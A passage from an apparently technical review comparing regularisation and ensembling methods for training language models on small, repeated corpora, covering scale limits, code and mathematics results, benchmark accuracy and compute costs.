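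The 12.9 for q0 is about two and a half times Kim and colleagues' limit at least partly because it is measured against a weaker baseline. Kim and colleagues' reference already repeats the text for the best number of epochs, while nanochat's loss at 100 million tokens is far above what a better recipe reaches in a single epoch. Dividing 12.9 by 4.0, the gain Mandal and colleagues' model gets from four ordinary epochs, roughly corrects for this. The result is about 3.2, close to the 3.75 of Kim and colleagues' best trained ensemble. The correction assumes that the two recipes' curves stay the same factor apart at every corpus size, which no one has checked.

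Multiplying estimates of how much extra data each method is worth is no safer than ranking them. Suppose that method B trained on 200 million tokens matches method A trained on 268 million, and that method A matches the reference trained on twice as much data. Method B then matches the reference trained on 536 million tokens, but only if method A's factor of two stays constant as the corpus grows and both comparisons use the same method A, text, tokeniser and validation set.

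Heavy weight decay and the masked copy nearly meet these conditions, since Xu and colleagues drew their text from Kim and colleagues' corpus and used a similar recipe as their reference. But Xu and colleagues used a different tokeniser, added dropout and changed the learning-rate schedule. Their 1.34 also applies to models of unlimited size, while the 2.09 applies to a model someone trained. They repeated their runs on 100 million tokens with five seeds, whereas each q0 loss comes from a single run.

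The gains from the masked copy and ensembling could also overlap. Both counter the effects of memorising particular passages, so an ensemble may already remove some of the error that masking would prevent. Neither group has trained an ensemble of models with the masked copy.

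## Larger models, other kinds of text and downstream tasks

Researchers measured most of the gains from regularisation on models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, usually as validation loss on English web text. Developers of large models have far more text and care about performance on tasks.

### How large the experiments were

The table gives the largest values each study reached, so values in the same row may come from different runs. For example, Lovelace and colleagues trained their 5-billion-parameter model on 500 million unique tokens, not 6 billion.

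| Study | Largest model (parameters) | Most unique tokens | Most epochs | Repeat runs | Regularisers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 1.6 billion | 64 | three seeds for the main fit | weight decay |
| Xu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 400 million | 64 for autoregressive models, 800 for diffusion | five seeds at 100 million tokens | weight decay, masked copy |
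| Lovelace and colleagues | 5 billion | 6 billion | 16 | two configurations trained twice | weight decay |
| Chen and colleagues | 150 million | 75 million | about 300 | not stated | token noise, reordering, target offset |
| *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* | 8 billion, already trained | 100 million | 180 | not stated | masking, dropout, weight decay, noise on embeddings |

The largest experiment on repetition itself remains Muennighoff and colleagues' model with 8.7 billion parameters, which did not test stronger regularisation.

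Large models train on far more text and use far more compute than the models in Kim and colleagues' and Lovelace and colleagues' experiments. In Huang and colleagues' survey, conventional models with 10 to 100 billion parameters had a median of 210 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio they would train on 2 to 21 trillion tokens, over a thousand times Kim and colleagues' largest corpus. Kim and colleagues' runs had between 0.14 and 11 unique tokens per parameter. Training Chinchilla in 2022, at 20 tokens per parameter, took about 20,000 times as much compute as the largest of Lovelace and colleagues' test runs, which used 3 × 10^19 operations.

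### Measured and extrapolated gains

Kim and colleagues trained models of four sizes on four corpora, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, with ensembles of up to five members. Their data efficiency of 5.17 at 200 million tokens is already an extrapolation. On larger corpora the extrapolation starts further from the limit, because their largest model has 1.1 unique tokens per parameter at 1.6 billion tokens, compared with 0.14 at 200 million. They tested how much the estimate varies between seeds, but not in cases where the best run is far from the limit.

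They expect the same data efficiency on larger corpora, but their fitted curves cannot show whether any gain would remain at the scale of large models. The gap between the standard recipe and the limit for ensembles is 0.58 nats at 200 million tokens. With a shared exponent of 0.235, it shrinks to about 0.07 nats at 2 trillion tokens. The lowest possible losses in the fitted curves also differ by 0.07 nats, ranging from 1.89 to 1.96.

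Extrapolating to larger models on a small corpus has worked better. Lovelace and colleagues fitted their law to models of up to 1 billion parameters, then used it to choose a 2.5-billion-parameter model with λ = 1.0 for 500 million tokens. This model had the lowest perplexity of all their test models on that corpus.

The best weight decay also changes as the corpus grows. For Xu and colleagues' smallest model (72 million parameters), the best λ fell from 0.4 at 100 million tokens to the usual 0.1 at 300 and 400 million. Decay was still strong at 0.1 because the model's best learning rate was 0.01, ten times the best rate for the three largest models. At these settings, a weight with no gradient halved in about 690 steps, less than half an epoch of the largest corpus.

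### Code and mathematics

Xu and colleagues tested the masked copy on code from Stack-V2 as well as on web text. The table compares the reductions in loss for models trained on 100 million tokens, with one run per model size on each kind of text.

| Parameters | Code loss without masked copy (nats) | Code loss with masked copy (nats) | Reduction on code | Reduction on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
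| 72 million | 1.064 | 1.054 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| 141 million | 1.020 | 1.012 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| 257 million | 1.005 | 0.985 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| 664 million | 0.996 | 0.988 | 0.008 | 0.034 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.983 | 0.967 | 0.016 | 0.031 |

The smaller gains on code are about as large as the variation between seeds that Kim and colleagues measured on web text. But all five model sizes improved, which would happen by chance only about 3 percent of the time if the method had no effect. The gain is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Models also overfit code sooner than most web text, so settings tuned on web text may have left the baseline under-regularised, and tuning it on code could remove some of the gain.

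In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, selective masking raised average accuracy on code by four points. Accuracy rose from 33.5 to 39.6 on HumanEval and from 22.7 to 30.5 on LiveCodeBench, but fell from 30.8 to 28.8 on MBPP. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the improvement there is ten more solved problems.

The same experiments also measured skills that the scarce text does not teach. With ordinary dropout during training on code, accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 42.4 to 13.5 percent. With selective masking, it was 45.1 percent. The masking applied only to the scarce text, which may have protected the model's other skills. Reporting each method at its best checkpoint inflates the scores and could favour methods whose accuracy stays near its peak for longer.

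Corpora that are small because little text exists remain a gap in the research. The web corpora in these studies are sampled from very large collections, so even 100 million tokens come from a great many websites. A complete corpus of that size in Basque, or on one branch of mathematics, would probably have fewer authors and subjects, so the best settings for a web sample may not suit it.

### Benchmark accuracy

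The next table gives average benchmark accuracy in percent. The chance column shows the score expected from guessing. Xu and colleagues' average covers their six multiple-choice tests.

| Study | Method compared with baseline | Chance | Baseline | With method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | heavy weight decay and five-model ensemble | 33 | about 55 | 64.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | masked copy | 33 | 42.7 | 45.0 |
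| Chen and colleagues | 5% replacement, right-to-left prediction and offset | 40 | 41.0 | 42.9 |
| Gao and colleagues | feed-forward dropout of 0.1 | 31 | 46.8 | 51.3 |

The strongest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who trained models on 200 million tokens and tested them on elementary science questions (ARC-Easy), physical common sense (PIQA) and science exam questions (SciQ). Their gain of 9 points is far larger than the standard error of their averages, which is about 0.7 points. Their best single model with heavy weight decay scored 60.7, so regularisation accounts for more than half of the gain and ensembling for the rest.

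They also found that benchmark accuracy starts to decline after about twice as many epochs as validation loss takes to start rising. A developer who stops training when validation loss is lowest may therefore stop too early to get the best benchmark accuracy.

Xu and colleagues report that the masked copy raised accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, from 45.1 to 55.3 percent. This is weak evidence of better reading, because the baseline is below the 50 percent that random guessing would give, and a change in how often the model answers "yes" could produce the whole gain. About 62 percent of BoolQ's correct answers are "yes", so a model that ignored the passage would score about 45 percent if it answered "yes" 30 percent of the time, and about 55 percent if it did so 72 percent of the time. The average over the other five tests rises by only 0.8 points. The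 largest gain among them, 2.2 points on SciQ, is about one standard error of the difference.

Chen and colleagues tested eight of their configurations after the final learning-rate decay.

| Configuration | Validation loss (nats) | Mean accuracy (percent) | COPA (percent) | Mean without COPA (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.000 | 41.0 | 50 | 38.7 |
| 15% replacement | 3.826 | 42.5 | 54 | 39.7 |
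| Right-to-left | 3.910 | 42.5 | 56 | 39.1 |
| Offset 5 | 3.870 | 43.3 | 60 | 39.2 |
| 15% replacement + right-to-left | 3.884 | 41.2 | 50 | 39.1 |
| 15% replacement + offset 5 | 3.909 | 41.2 | 52 | 38.4 |
| Right-to-left + offset 5 | 3.824 | 42.1 | 55 | 38.9 |
| 5% replacement + right-to-left + offset 5 | 3.792 | 42.9 | 58 | 39.1 |

All seven altered configurations beat the baseline on mean accuracy, but the baseline is only 1 point above chance. Most of the differences come from COPA, a test of cause and effect. Its scores are whole percentages, which suggests it has 100 questions, and a score on that many questions would vary by about 5 points through luck alone. Without COPA, the best configuration is 1 point above the baseline and another is below it.

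The choice of benchmarks also weakens the test. Chen and colleagues began with more tasks and dropped those on which the models scored at chance or hardly differed. They say the remaining tasks rank the models in a plausible order relative to validation loss. If that was a reason to keep them, the results on them are not independent evidence that lower loss brings higher accuracy.

Lovelace and colleagues measured the average loss in bits per byte on 19 language-understanding tasks. This is less noisy than accuracy because it changes with every shift in the model's probabilities, not only when the chosen answer changes. For 250 million unique tokens and 10^19 operations, heavy weight decay lowered this loss from 1.52 to 1.36. The models chosen using their penalty law had the lowest task loss in all three comparisons with the two older laws, by 0.04 to 0.05. Near the point where heavy and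 standard decay perform equally, perplexity and task loss were sometimes best at different settings, but the differences were small.

These results suggest that large reductions in loss improve task performance. Reductions of a few hundredths of a nat are too small for these benchmarks to detect at this scale.

### Continued training on mathematics

When Kim and colleagues continued training Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens of mathematics from MegaMath-Web-Pro, they also tested smaller batches and ensembling. They compared the results with those of a model trained once on all 73 billion tokens of the collection. The averages below are calculated from the three benchmark scores, because some of the published averages do not match them.

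| Training | GSM8K | MATH | MathQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 6.9 | 35.1 | 23.4 |
| 4 billion tokens, batch of 512 | 38.4 | 14.4 | 39.0 | 30.6 |
| Same, batch of 64 | 44.5 | 17.6 | 41.3 | 34.5 |
| Same, four epochs | 44.1 | 19.7 | 42.6 | 35.5 |
| Two such models, averaged | 49.3 | 21.8 | 45.1 | 38.7 |
| Four such models, averaged | 51.8 | 23.0 | 46.1 | 40.3 |
| Eight such models, averaged | 53.0 | 23.5 | 45.3 | 40.6 |
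| 73 billion tokens, batch of 512 | 49.5 | 23.4 | 44.8 | 39.2 |

The eight-model ensemble gains 10.0 points over ordinary training on 4 billion tokens. Smaller batches contribute 3.9 points, repetition 1.0 and ensembling 5.1. The gain from repetition is uneven, and accuracy on GSM8K falls slightly.

Kim and colleagues describe the result as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. This overstates the effect of repetition and ensembling, because the model trained on 73 billion tokens used the larger batch. A smaller batch would have given that model more updates from the same text and probably improved it too, though perhaps by less, since it already received many more updates. The ensemble's 1.4-point lead also comes mostly from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The two are practically equal on MATH, which has harder competition problems.

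Eight models that each read 4 billion tokens four times process 128 billion tokens in total. An ensemble of four processes only 64 billion, fewer than the single large run, and still scores 1.1 points higher. Averaging the models' weights also works here, unlike in training from scratch, where the weights probably end up too far apart. Eight models merged this way scored 41.3, slightly above the ensemble, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than a single model.

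*Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* reports an experiment on 100 million tokens of mathematics. Every run used 5 billion training tokens, with the mathematics repeated 1 to 30 times and general text making up the rest. Accuracy on mathematics kept rising up to 30 repetitions. But more repetition also raised the share of mathematics in training from 2 to 60 percent, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of repeating text from the effect of training on more mathematics and less general text.

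### What the methods cost

The table compares the compute that the main methods need.

| Method | Compute per epoch | Epochs to the best loss | Compute when the model is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy weight decay, 300 million parameters | unchanged | 16 instead of 8 | unchanged |
| 15% replacement | almost unchanged | 28 instead of 16 | unchanged |
| 5% replacement, right-to-left and offset | almost unchanged | 68 instead of 16 | unchanged |
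| Masked copy | about double | unchanged by design | unchanged |
| Ensemble of five | five times | usually twice as many per member | five times |
| Diffusion model | about the same | 500 to 800 planned instead of 16 or 32 | several passes to write a text |

Dropout adds almost nothing to each step. Selective masking adds one pass over the scarce text and a trial run without masking.

Tuning can take more compute than the final run. Xu and colleagues tried 27 combinations of weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs, with three values of each, for their 257-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens. Their longest runs on 400 million tokens took about eight hours on eight H100 GPUs. This kind of search is feasible at that scale but not for a model trained on trillions of tokens, where developers would need rules for predicting the settings from smaller runs. Xu and colleagues name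 such rules as a natural next step.

### Reported practice in large models

Lovelace and colleagues describe repeated training on the same text as widespread. They cite Olmo 3, an open model, as an example of training more often on selected high-quality subsets. They also cite Olmo 3 and SmolLM2, a small open model, as examples of models with a later training stage on specialised text. They do not say how many times the developers of either model repeated each subset, or what weight decay and dropout those developers used.

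There is less evidence that large models are trained with these regularisation methods. Chen and colleagues say that older methods of reordering text or changing the prediction task are not widely used in general-purpose pretraining. They use a weight decay of 0.033, below the usual 0.1, following a published recipe from DCLM, an open project on training data. Kim and colleagues note that some of the strongest open models instead extend their data with synthetic text, which another model writes by rephrasing existing documents. None of these studies names a large model that uses heavy weight decay or token noise to counter repetition, but developers may use such methods without publishing them.

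Repeating a small subset of a large mixture also differs from repeating a whole corpus. Kim and colleagues' distilled models, which trained mostly on generated text, did best with a weight decay of λ = 0.1. A large model trained mostly on fresh text may therefore not need heavy weight decay overall, but it could still overfit to the few sources it is trained on often. Selective masking, which regularises only those sources, would suit this case better, but the only tests so far are on models of up to 8 billion parameters and 20 million tokens of specialised text.
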